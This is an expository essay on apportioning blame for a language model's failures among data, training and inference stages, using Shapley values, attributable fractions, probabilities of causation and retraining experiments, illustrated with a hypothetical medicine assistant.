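Averaging each column of the table gives 15.3 points to data, 15.3 to training and 7.3 to inference, or about 40%, 40% and 19% of the total. These averages are Shapley values. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953 to divide the winnings of players who do better together than apart. According to *Mathematical indices for the influence of risk factors* (Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2021), Cox first applied it to risk factors, Eide and Gefeller built on that work to propose average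 attributable fractions, and Land and Gefeller later supplied a justification from game theory.

A shorter calculation gives the same numbers and makes the rule easier to judge. Of the 38 points, 14 require both the data flaw and the training flaw. Repairing either flaw removes all 14, so the credit goes to whichever one the developer repairs first. Data comes before training in half of the six orders, so each gets 7 points on average. The 16 points that require all three flaws go to whichever flaw the developer repairs first, so each gets a third of them on average. The Shapley value therefore gives each cause the effect it has alone and divides every joint effect equally among the causes that take part in it.

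Researchers have applied the rule to several diseases. In a survey of 4,270 residents of Hordaland, a Norwegian county, Ferguson and colleagues attribute 60.2% of chronic cough to three factors: smoking (35.0 percentage points), whether a person lives in a town or the country (12.7), and dust or gas at work (12.5). *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* (Kargin, 2003) discusses Land and Gefeller's figures for heart attacks, which attribute 77% of cases to smoking and three kinds of abnormal cholesterol together, including 21 percentage points to smoking.

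Kargin also proposes reporting how much each credit varies from order to order. The standard deviation is 11 points for smoking in the heart attack example and 14 points for data in the medicine assistant, nearly as large as the average of 15.3. Kargin treats this spread as statistical error and tests the shares for significance. That seems a mistake, because the spread would remain even if the eight rates were known exactly, so studying more patients or answers would not reduce it.

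### Facts and conventions in the axioms

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms, and Kargin notes that relaxing any one of them allows infinitely many other rules. The usual set has four axioms, and some are much more relevant to causation than others.

The dummy axiom, in its simplest form, assigns no share to a cause that makes no difference in any combination. This is nearly a fact about causes, and an experimenter can check whether it applies. Inference is not a dummy in the medicine assistant, because the high temperature causes harm when combined with either of the other flaws.

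The efficiency axiom requires the shares of the three stages to add up to the whole joint effect, which is 38 points here. The size of the joint effect is a fact about the system, but this requirement is a bookkeeping rule, and attributable fractions can break it without being wrong.

The symmetry axiom gives equal shares to two causes that have the same effect in every combination. The eight rates show that data and training meet this condition. But when a failure needs both flaws, the rates don't show that each is responsible for half of it. Equal division is a convention based on fairness, or perhaps just on having no reason to prefer either cause. Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano acknowledge this about their own index for deaths, which divides each death equally among the illnesses the person had. They write that when nobody can investigate every death in depth, it is "natural and convenient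 to assume" that all the illnesses were equally responsible.

The last axiom, additivity, requires that if someone calculates the shares separately for questions about doses and questions about side effects, the two sets of shares add up to the shares for all the questions together. This rules out dividing the joint effect in proportion to what each cause does alone, which many people would find at least as fair as dividing it equally.

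Suppose that on the dose questions the data flaw alone causes 3 failures, the training flaw alone causes 1, and the two together cause 8. Proportional division gives data 6 and training 2. On the side-effect questions, each flaw alone causes 1 failure and the two together again cause 8, so each gets 4. Data's total is 10 out of 16. Pooling the questions before dividing raises data's share to 10.7, because the data flaw alone then causes 4 failures and the training flaw alone causes 2. The Shapley value gives data 9 either way. That consistency is a reason to prefer it as an accounting method, but doesn't show that data caused 9 of the failures.

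Epidemiologists have proposed proportional rules too, as Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano report. The economist Feldman (2007) derives two rules from elementary axioms. One treats every order as equally likely, and the other gives each factor a share equal to the probability that it is the most important. The choice of rule affects the shares in the medicine assistant example. Dividing all 38 points in proportion to the effect each flaw has on its own would give data 50%, training 50% and inference nothing, although lowering the temperature would halve the failure rate.

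The axioms do not determine how finely to divide the causes. If training and inference are treated as a single stage, there are only two orders to average over. Data gets 34 points in one and 2 in the other, for an average of 18. Its share rises from 40% to 47%, although nothing about the system has changed. This is a serious weakness in any percentage quoted for language models, because the borders between their stages are partly conventional.

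### Reporting the interaction separately

A more cautious approach is to leave the joint effects undivided and list the failures by the flaws required to cause them, as in the earlier breakdown of the medicine assistant's failures. The list would have seven items, one for each stage and each combination of stages. Data alone and training alone account for 2 points each, and inference alone for none. Combinations account for the other 34 points, mainly data with training (14) and all three together (16). The dispute over shares is therefore almost entirely about how to divide those 34 points.

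Separate reporting can also help a developer choose a repair. A tutorial for epidemiologists by VanderWeele and Knol (2014) describes a method that splits the effect of one cause into the part that would remain without a second cause and the part that depends on the second cause. In the deployed assistant, the data flaw adds 34 points to the failure rate. With the scoring rule repaired, it would add only 4, so 30 of the 34 points, or 88%, depend on the training flaw. A developer who can't replace the data can therefore remove most of the data flaw's effect by repairing the scoring rule.

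The method has two drawbacks. The number of items roughly doubles with each added cause, reaching 1,023 for ten causes. The list also doesn't rank the stages, though people often want a ranking.

This approach also involves some convention, because the size of an interaction depends on the scale. On the difference scale, the three-way interaction is the largest item. On the ratio scale, the data flaw doubles the failure rate, the training flaw doubles it, and the high temperature alone leaves it unchanged. The pairwise interactions multiply it by a further 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Together these factors would raise the original 2% to 45%, but the actual rate is 40%, so the three-way interaction multiplies the rate by 0.89, a slight reduction.

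### When every order gives the same shares

With two causes, the credit for repairing one of them first differs from the credit for repairing it last by exactly the interaction between them, so the credits are equal if there is no interaction. With more causes, a cause gets the same credit in every order if and only if its effect doesn't depend on which other flaws are present. When this is true of every cause, there is no interaction and the effects simply add.

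When the effects of the flaws simply add, sequential fractions, their average and the separate report all give the same result. If this were true of the medicine assistant, it would fail 6% of the time rather than 40%. Data and training would each account for 2 of the 4 extra percentage points, and inference for none. If the flaws interact at all, at least part of the division depends on a convention.

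Benichou cites a related result by Walter, who showed that the fractions for separate exposures add up to the joint fraction if nobody has more than one of the exposures, or if the effects are additive. The first condition doesn't hold for data and training, because every answer is exposed to both.

Changing the scale can make an interaction disappear. The effects of smoking and asbestos roughly multiply in the 1979 death rates, so their logarithms roughly add. On the logarithmic scale, smoking accounts for 58% of the joint effect if it is removed first and 60% if it is removed last. Measured in deaths, its share is 92% if removed first and 19% if removed last. The logarithmic shares are not shares of deaths, so anyone deciding how many deaths a measure would prevent needs the differences in death rates. Land and Gefeller have proposed a multiplicative version of the Shapley value, which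 averages logarithms. For the medicine assistant, it gives about 44% to data, 44% to training and 12% to inference, compared with 40%, 40% and 19% in points.

### The order of the pipeline

Data comes before training, and training before inference. It is tempting to let this order decide. One could start with the sound system and introduce the flaws as the pipeline would. The data flaw adds 2 points, the training flaw then adds 16 and the high temperature adds 20, so inference gets 53% of the blame and data 5%. Or one could start with the flawed system and repair it in pipeline order, in which case data gets 89% and inference nothing. Both calculations follow the pipeline, and they give opposite answers. (The Shapley value avoids this problem, because it averages over every order along with its reverse.)

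Some researchers use asymmetric Shapley values, which drop the symmetry axiom and favor orders that fit a known causal sequence. When that sequence is complete, as it is for three successive stages, only one order remains, and the result is an ordinary sequential division. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which examines financial losses caused by AI agents, cites a finding that these values give counter-intuitive results outside a restricted class of models. Even without that problem, the order in which two conditions arose doesn't show how much of their joint effect belongs to each.

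Time order matters when one cause changes another. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) uses the example of smoking in pregnancy, which raises the risk of low birthweight, which in turn raises the risk of mild intellectual disability. An analysis that holds birthweight constant leaves out the harm that smoking does through birthweight. Mason and Tu therefore divide the total according to the causal sequence.

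*Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) gives another example, in which a campaign against high blood pressure follows an improvement in people's diets. The campaign can't prevent strokes that better diets have already prevented directly, and the usual calculations allow for this. But they ignore that better diets also lower blood pressure, which leaves less for the campaign to treat. Repairing a language model's earlier training data can have a similar indirect effect. If developers filter the reinforcement learning problems by the model's ability, as they did for Olmo 3, the repair will also change which problems the model practices on. An experiment that repaired the data but kept the old problems would leave out this effect.

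Following the chain shows what would happen after a repair, but it doesn't remove the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a good example from Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why*. A drug activates certain proteins in the body and then works with them to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the drug's direct effect and its effect through the proteins are both zero, even though the treatment works.

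O'Connell and Ferguson (2020), in *Pathway-specific population attributable fractions*, argue that it would not be sensible to force the fractions for different pathways to add up to the total. Heavy drinking, for example, may cause strokes through blood pressure, through body weight and in other ways, and the fractions for these pathways typically add up to more than the total for drinking. An earlier method does make the direct and indirect fractions add up to the total, but only by calculating the indirect fraction from a comparison of two imaginary populations, one without the direct pathway and another without either, instead of using the population that actually has the strokes.

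VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out, instead reports chains and interactions separately. Suppose that an automatic procedure chooses the medicine assistant's scoring rule. With flawed data it always picks the flawed rule, and with repaired data it does so half the time. If the temperature stays high, repairing the data lowers the average failure rate from 40% to 4%. Of those 36 points:

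- 4 are due to the data flaw alone;
- 2 arise only because flawed data makes the flawed rule more common;
- 15 are due to an interaction with a flawed rule that the procedure would have picked anyway;
- 15 are due to an interaction with a flawed rule that it picked because of the data.

This accounts for every point without deciding whether the last 15 are "really" a data problem or a training problem.

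### Shapley shares for machine-learning failures

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the rule to explain why a model gets worse when it moves from one setting to another. The paper treats each change in the data as a player in the game. One player might be a change in the distribution of patients' ages, and another a change in the distribution of vital signs among patients of a given age. To estimate how well the model would do if only some of these changes had happened, the paper gives more weight to the original records that resemble the new setting. It then averages each change's effect over the possible orders of the changes.

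This method requires a diagram of which variables affect which, and the same drop in performance can lead to different attributions under different diagrams. In one example, a model predicts an outcome from a single measurement. If the measurement causes the outcome, a shift in the measurement explains the drop. If the outcome causes the measurement, a shift in the outcome can produce exactly the same drop, so the performance figures alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

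Their main case study used a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained it on hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing some of the older patients to create a known difference, and tested it on hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. When they added older patients to the training data and trained a new model, the gap in error between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The method had identified a useful repair, but there was no reason to expect the two percentages to match, because adding older patients to the training data is different from making the South's patients younger.

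More recent work applies the idea to agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns an agent repeatedly, keeping some steps as they were in the failed run and letting the agent redo the rest. If a failure requires errors at two steps, each step looks fully responsible when it is tested with the other left wrong, and the effects add up to about 2. Each looks irrelevant when the agent redoes the other step and usually gets it right, and the effects then add up to about 0. The Shapley value gives each step 0.5. The paper reasonably calls shared responsibility the truth here, but the reruns establish only that the failure needed both errors, and the equal split comes from the symmetry axiom.

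*CausalLoss-Fin* also uses Shapley shares and reruns the agent under changed conditions. It cites a benchmark whose designers argue that a failure involving several agents often has more than one plausible attribution, and that treating one as uniquely correct is an artifact of benchmark design.

Such experiments matter because researchers often estimate Shapley-type scores without them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores for features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. Most of the apparent agreement disappeared after statistical correction. Scoring methods could also agree with each other without agreeing with the measured effects. So the rates behind a Shapley share may be wrong, and even with correct rates, the share depends on the axioms.

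### Setting priorities and predicting repairs

The best defense of Shapley shares is that people have to set priorities before they know which repairs will be possible, or in what order, and an average over all the orders favors no particular plan. Ferguson and colleagues use the Hordaland figures this way to conclude that any program against chronic cough should give priority to smoking. The rule also gives shares to causes that one-at-a-time tests miss. When the model could have learned a false claim from either the pretraining text or the fine-tuning examples, the Shapley value assigns half of the effect to each source.

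The objection to averaging over the six possible repair orders is that a developer follows only one of them. In the medicine assistant, data's share is 15.3 points, but fixing the data removes 34, 16, 4 or 2 points, depending on what the developer has already repaired. Someone who reads data's 40% share as a forecast will be badly wrong if the data is fixed first, and wrong in the other direction if it is fixed last.

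Even the ranking can mislead. Suppose the duplicated false claim adds 30 points to the failure rate, whether the model learned it from one source or both, and a high temperature separately adds 10. The Shapley value assigns 15 points to each source and 10 to the temperature. A developer who plans to remove both sources can reasonably start with them. But a developer who has time for only one repair should lower the temperature, even though it is ranked last, because removing just one source would prevent no failures.

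## Whether a stage caused one particular output

Shares and attributable fractions describe failure rates over many answers, but a complaint is usually about one answer. Suppose a user of the medicine assistant sends the developer a transcript in which the assistant cites a study that doesn't exist. Lowering the temperature would have reduced the failure rate from 40% to 20%. From these two rates alone, the developer can conclude only that the probability that the high temperature caused this failure is between 50% and 100%.

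Courts face the same difficulty when somebody sues over an illness. *Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, 2021) describes a Ms. Jones, who developed diabetes after several years of taking Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. Her expert has to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it caused hers (specific causation). Researchers can study general causation by comparing groups of people. But Ms. Jones also had a high body-mass index, high blood pressure and a diabetic parent, and there is rarely any separate science for working out which factor made one person ill. The expert usually has to rely on the same group studies, even though epidemiology focuses on general causation, as Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in a guide for American judges.

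### Cases that would have happened anyway

"Attributable" has two meanings. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part. Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but an exposure can play a part in a case that would have happened anyway. The excess fraction is the proportion of all cases that are excess cases, and the etiologic fraction is the proportion that are etiologic cases. The attributable fractions for the medicine assistant are excess fractions, because they come from comparing failure rates.

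Greenland and Robins imagine a group of former soldiers who were near a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia. Without the radiation there would have been 18 cases, so 6 of the 24 are excess cases, an excess fraction of 25%.

The radiation might have caused mutations in six people and left everyone else's risk unchanged, in which case the etiologic fraction is also 25%. Or it might have brought every case forward by five years. Without it, the six people who fell ill in the last five years would then have stayed healthy until after the 20 years, and the other 18 would have fallen ill within the 20 years but later than they did. In that case the radiation harmed all 24, and the etiologic fraction is 100%. Choosing between these accounts requires knowing how radiation causes leukemia. A larger study would not help, because both accounts predict 24 cases with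 the radiation and 18 without it.

One cause can also act before another that would have had the same effect. In a second example, a machine gun kills a soldier at the Somme ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, even if the shell would have killed him anyway, but without the bullet the day's death toll might have been the same.

A model's answer has no date of onset, but one failure could still replace another. The assistant might invent one study at the high temperature and a different one at the low temperature. The temperature then helped cause the citation that the user saw, but the answer would have failed either way. The failure is "due to the temperature" if "failure" means this particular invention, but not if it means any invention. The failure rates count any invention, so an attributable fraction leaves such cases out. The difference could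 matter to the user if one invented study recommended a dangerous dose and the other did not.

### The courts' doubling rule

In an American civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the injury. Some courts have turned this into a relative risk threshold of 2. If an exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, the attributable fraction among exposed people is above 50%, and these courts treat that fraction as the probability that the exposure made the plaintiff ill. *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about the swine flu vaccine and a nerve disorder called Guillain-Barré syndrome, applied this reasoning (quoted in Schachtman Law, 2011, a lawyer's blog). A later decision quoted on the same blog went further, holding that under California law epidemiological results must show a relative risk above 2 to be useful to a jury on specific causation.

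Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, writes that equating the attributable fraction with the probability of causation without qualification is one of the most common errors among expert witnesses. By then the error had entered judicial precedents and legislation.

The rule is reasonable when the exposure more than doubles the risk. If the study is sound and the plaintiff resembles the people in it, the exposure probably did cause the illness. But a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause. Greenland and Robins give the example of an exposure that halves the time each person has left to live. If death rates are otherwise constant, the exposure exactly doubles them, and the usual formula gives a 50% probability of causation, although the exposure hastened every death. *Epidemiological evidence in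 law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, therefore treats the formula as a lower bound on that probability.

Paying everyone in proportion doesn't solve the problem either. In the 1980s Senator Orrin Hatch proposed giving each exposed patient the attributable fraction of full compensation. The 24 leukemia patients would each get 25%, which makes sense if the radiation harmed six of them and nobody knows which six, but not if it harmed them all. Such awards can also add up to more than the full loss. Based on the 1979 death rates, a smoker who had worked with asbestos could claim 80% of the loss from the asbestos company and 90% from the tobacco company. Greenland and Robins suggest setting a rule for splitting the part that both exposures caused together, but they consider choosing the rule a legal problem rather than a scientific one.

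### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity is the probability that a failure which did occur would not have occurred without a given cause. It applies the idea of an excess case to a single event. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much one can learn about it from a randomized comparison. Let p₁ be the failure rate with the flaw and p₀ the rate without it. If the flaw does not lower the failure rate overall, then:

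(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

The limits arise because the failure rates don't determine how many questions fail at both temperatures. Out of 100 questions, the medicine assistant fails on 40 at the high temperature and 20 at the low one. If the 20 are all among the 40, lowering the temperature would have prevented half of the 40 failures, and the probability of necessity is 50%. If the two groups don't overlap, lowering the temperature would have prevented all 40 failures while producing 20 new ones on other questions, and the probability is 100%.

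The same calculation works for the other repairs.

| Flaw | Rate with the flaw | Rate without it | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| data, with the other two flaws present | 40% | 6% | 85% to 100% |
| training, with the other two flaws present | 40% | 6% | 85% to 100% |
| high temperature, with the other two flaws present | 40% | 20% | 50% to 100% |
| high temperature, in an otherwise sound system | 2% | 2% | 0% to 100% |

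Data and training are each more likely than not to have caused a given failure of the deployed system, so the courts' standard of proof doesn't distinguish between them. In the last row, the high temperature doesn't change the failure rate of the otherwise sound system, but it could still have been necessary for every failure that occurred, if it prevents as many failures as it causes.

The lower limit is the exact answer only if the flaw never prevents a failure, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity and epidemiologists call "no prevention". Asbestos probably never protects anyone from lung cancer, but a high temperature can prevent a failure because random sampling sometimes avoids a wrong answer. If this happens on any of the test questions, the probability of necessity for the temperature is above 50%, but the two rates don't show by how much.

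More detailed measurements can narrow the range. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived tighter bounds by using other characteristics of the cases. Suppose half of the 100 questions are about common medicines and half about rare ones, with these results:

| Questions | Failures at high temperature | Failures at low temperature | Probability of necessity |
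|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on common medicines | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 on rare medicines | 35 | 20 | 43% to 86% |
| all 100 | 40 | 20 | 50% to 88% |

The assistant never fails on common medicines at the low temperature, so the high temperature was necessary for all five failures there. On rare medicines, it answers only 30 questions correctly at the low temperature and fails on the other 20, so lowering the temperature could have prevented at most 30 of the 35 failures. Considering the two groups separately lowers the upper limit for all 100 questions from 100% to 88%. Knowledge of the mechanism can also help, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to use incomplete knowledge of the causal structure.

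Combining an experiment with records of what people chose for themselves can narrow the range further. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a patient who died after taking a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, so the trial alone puts the lower limit on the probability that the drug caused the death at only 12.5%. Among patients who made their own choice, however, 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users die.

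In a group of 1,000 of these users and 1,000 of these non-users, the trial's results imply that 28 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so the two users who died would have survived without the drug. The probability of necessity is therefore 100%, barring sampling error. The numbers are contrived, and the argument holds only if both studies describe the same kind of patient. Still, a developer whose customers choose their own temperatures could in principle combine usage logs with a randomized test in the same way.

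### When either flaw would have been enough

The probability of necessity relies on the "but-for" test, which a supposed cause passes if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the standard counterexample. An arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes it. Either alone would have started the fire, so removing one would not have prevented it, and neither passes the test. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

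The model's output is also overdetermined when the false claim appears in both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning examples. The model would still have repeated the claim if only one source had been removed, so the probability of necessity is zero for each.

Preemption is a subtler problem for the but-for test. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's hits it first. Her throw broke the bottle, but it fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

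Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with both problems by letting other circumstances change. Roughly, something is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in some altered situation, such as one in which the arsonist drops the match but there is no lightning. Further conditions exclude Billy's throw because his rock never hit the intact bottle. But this works only if the description of the events includes whose rock hit. If it includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, it doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, so the definition counts both as causes.

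The eight-rate table is a crude description of this sort because it omits how the flaws led to a particular answer. More detail might not settle the case of the duplicated claim either. One rock reaches the bottle before the other, but both sets of text adjust the same weights, and it isn't clear what it would mean for one set to produce the answer before the other.

### Degree of responsibility

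Counting both the match and the lightning as causes doesn't distinguish a fire that needed both from a fire that needed only one. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) therefore gives each cause a score, called the degree of responsibility. The score is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0.

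If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

The table applies the rule to a failed answer from a system in which every flaw listed is present.

| What the failure needed | k | Score of each flaw | Total |
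|---|---|---|---|
| both of two flaws | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| either of two flaws | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| any one of three flaws | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| any two of three flaws | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

The totals vary, so the scores are not shares of a whole. Halpern says the degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all", and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Shapley values would add up to 1, with each flaw getting 1/2 in both of the top two rows, but they would hide that a single repair prevents the failure in the top row and does not prevent it in the second.

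*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) also points out that the degree of responsibility considers only the smallest set of changes and ignores how many such sets a cause belongs to. Suppose an answer fails if the inference flaw is present, or if the data and training flaws are both present. If all three are present, the developer has to repair inference and either data or training to prevent the failure. Each flaw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although inference is part of both solutions and the other two are each part of only one. The Shapley value gives inference 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each.

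Someone who scores 1/2 may still have to pay all the damages. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle simultaneously and either would have broken it, each scores 1/2. But Chockler and Halpern note that under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

All these scores require knowing what the failure depended on. When nobody knows, Chockler and Halpern average the score over the possibilities and call the result the degree of blame. They mainly apply it to what a person had reason to expect before acting, but one example applies it afterwards. Joe sprays insecticide on a field, which raises the chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and Glenn then catches one. In their model, 20% of people would have caught a cold anyway and 10% catch one only because of the spraying. Glenn is in one of these two groups,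 so the spraying's degree of blame is 1/3, or $100 of the $300 that the cold costs him.

That third is also Tian and Pearl's lower limit, because the model assumes that spraying never prevents a cold. Without this assumption, the two percentages would be consistent with any probability of necessity from one-third to 100%.

### One transcript and many

A developer with a single transcript and a record of the settings can rule out any flaw that was absent. If the assistant was running at the low temperature, the high temperature did not cause the failure. If a flaw was present, the failure rates usually give only a range for the probability that it caused the failure. The developer can be certain that it did if this kind of failure never happens without the flaw, as with the questions about common medicines. For an inference setting, the developer may also be able to test that one answer directly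 by rerunning the prompt with the same random numbers and a different setting.

The rates support a firmer prediction over many transcripts, where lowering the temperature should roughly halve the number of failures. But the developer can't tell from the rates which failures will disappear.

A probability calculated from a set of questions also applies only to a failure picked at random from that set. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* applies the same condition to patients. The proportion of cases that an exposure helped cause is the probability for one patient only if that patient is a random draw from the population. Users don't report failures at random. If the transcript they send in is about a rare medicine, the relevant range for the probability that the high temperature caused the failure is 43% to 86%, so that probability may be below 50%.

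## Retraining experiments that change more than one stage

The medicine assistant's eight failure rates are invented. To get real ones, a developer would have to build and test the repaired systems. The usual approach is ablation, which means removing or replacing one component and measuring what changes. The developer could replace the data and retrain, then put the old data back, change the scoring rule and retrain again. This would show what each repair achieves alone, but usually not whether the two flaws interact.

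Suppose another assistant fails on 40% of questions, and repairing either the data or the training alone lowers this to 30%. The failure rate after repairing both could still fall anywhere in a wide range.

| Failure rate with both repaired | Interaction | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +10 points | the preventable failures all need both flaws |
| 20% | 0 | each flaw causes its own failures |
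| 2% | −18 points | for many failures, either flaw is enough |

The interaction compares four failure rates. Let Y₁₁ be the rate with both flaws, Y₁₀ the rate with only the data flaw, Y₀₁ the rate with only the training flaw, and Y₀₀ the rate with neither. Then:

interaction = (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

The first bracket is the effect of the data flaw when the training is also flawed, and the second is its effect when the training is sound. A factorial experiment measures Y₀₀ because it tests every combination, whereas repairing one component at a time never produces it. In the medicine assistant, the interaction between data and training is 30 points at the high temperature (40 − 6 − 6 + 2) and 14 at the low one, so the three-way interaction is 16 points.

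Single ablations occasionally reveal an interaction. Repairing the medicine assistant's data cuts its 40% failure rate by 34 points, and so does repairing its training. If these effects simply added, the failure rate with both repairs would be −28%, so the interaction must be at least 28 points. We can work this out without building that system. In the example with 10-point reductions, single ablations don't show whether the repairs interact.

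### Cost and noise

With two settings for each of k components, a factorial experiment needs 2ᵏ systems, while repairing the components one at a time needs only k + 1. Three components therefore require eight systems instead of four, and ten require 1,024 instead of 11. But changing the temperature requires no retraining, so four trained models are enough for all eight versions of the medicine assistant. Versions that differ only in post-training can also share a pretraining run.

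Pretraining is still expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) estimates that training one model with 6.9 billion parameters takes about 20,000 GPU-hours and costs about $35,000. Training four such models three times each from scratch would cost about $420,000. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes testing many changes in a single pretraining run and gives a way to check beforehand whether they would interact. This method suits changes that affect different behaviors. If two flaws might together produce the same failure, a run that contains both gives only Y₁₁.

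Repeated runs are necessary because training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data, and models trained with different seeds behave differently. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is σ and each combination gets n independent runs. The average for one combination then has a variance of σ²/n. A simple difference between two combinations has a variance of 2σ²/n, and the interaction, which uses four combinations, has a variance of 4σ²/n. The standard error of the interaction is therefore √2 (about 1.4) times that of the simple difference.

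Measuring the interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes twice as many runs per combination. If the interaction is half as large as the simple difference, detecting it as clearly takes eight times as many runs. Testing each model on more questions doesn't solve this problem, because it measures that model's failure rate more precisely but doesn't show how much the rate would vary between training runs.

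Fine-tuning results can vary widely with the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the variance in accuracy across five seeds on standard language tasks, which ranged from 0.07 to 18.22 (standard deviations of about 0.3 and 4.3 percentage points). On the most variable task, an experiment with five runs per combination would have a standard error of 3.8 points for the interaction, so an interaction of less than about 8 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

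Pretraining seems steadier on average. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training mostly followed the same course, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones. A failure that involves rare words, such as the names of obscure medical studies, might therefore vary more between runs than a model's overall accuracy.

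A training change can also have a consistent effect on an average score while its effect on a particular test varies between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes models with 3 billion parameters, some of which were first trained on an artificial language. Across three seeds, this first phase raised the average score on a set of benchmarks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. But its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either harm or benefit.

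Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated part of a pretraining run from the same weights, with the same data in the same order, and still got different results. They attribute this to how training spreads the computation across GPUs.

### Rewriting part of the pretraining data

Nadkarni and colleagues found a way to test a contrast in the data with less compute than training a new model takes. They go back to a checkpoint partway through pretraining, restore the optimizer state from that point, and repeat the next stretch of training with some documents changed. To decide which documents to change, they choose test questions on which the model shows the behavior of interest and search the data for documents that might have caused it.

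They tried this on two sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. One experiment used sentences with two professions and a pronoun. The models did better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype of the profession it referred to. Swapping the gender of pronouns in training documents that mentioned these professions reduced the bias in both models.

Another experiment tested facts that the model had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Replacing the documents that mentioned both "Paris" and "France" lowered accuracy on such facts, but it remained 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name eliminated the learning, but required changing 17% to 44% of the documents instead of 0.5% to 5%. The data's share of the credit for a learned fact, like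 its share of the blame for a failure, therefore depends on how broadly one defines the relevant data.

These experiments change only the data, so they don't measure how stages interact. The facts that survived the narrower change may have had a second source in earlier batches. Testing that would require removing each source alone and then both together. The retraining also covered at most 500 steps early in pretraining, so the differences may not last through the rest of pretraining or through post-training.

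Still, the method produces two models that differ in a known part of their data. Giving both models the same post-training and comparing them before and after it would complete a two-by-two experiment.

### The last text before post-training

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, carried out an experiment of this kind. They took the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 after it had trained on 49 billion tokens and made six copies, or branches. Each branch trained on another 500 million tokens from a single source:

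- ordinary web text;
- web text selected with a different filter;
- discussions of norms and of how AI should behave;
- safety text, which combined harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers with critiques and revisions;
- mathematical web pages;
- synthetic educational text.

All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, followed by the same direct preference optimization. The preference training used 60,000 pairs of answers. It aimed to make the models more helpful and did not reward refusals.

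After supervised fine-tuning, the two branches had similar refusal rates. The web-text branch refused 89.5% of the harmful requests in three test sets, and the safety-text branch refused 88.2%. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text branch but only 24.0 in the safety-text branch. If a failure means not refusing a harmful request, the failure rates are as follows.

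| Last pretraining text | Before preference training | After preference training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| web text | 10.5% | 42.7% | 32.2 points |
| safety text | 11.8% | 35.8% | 24.0 points |

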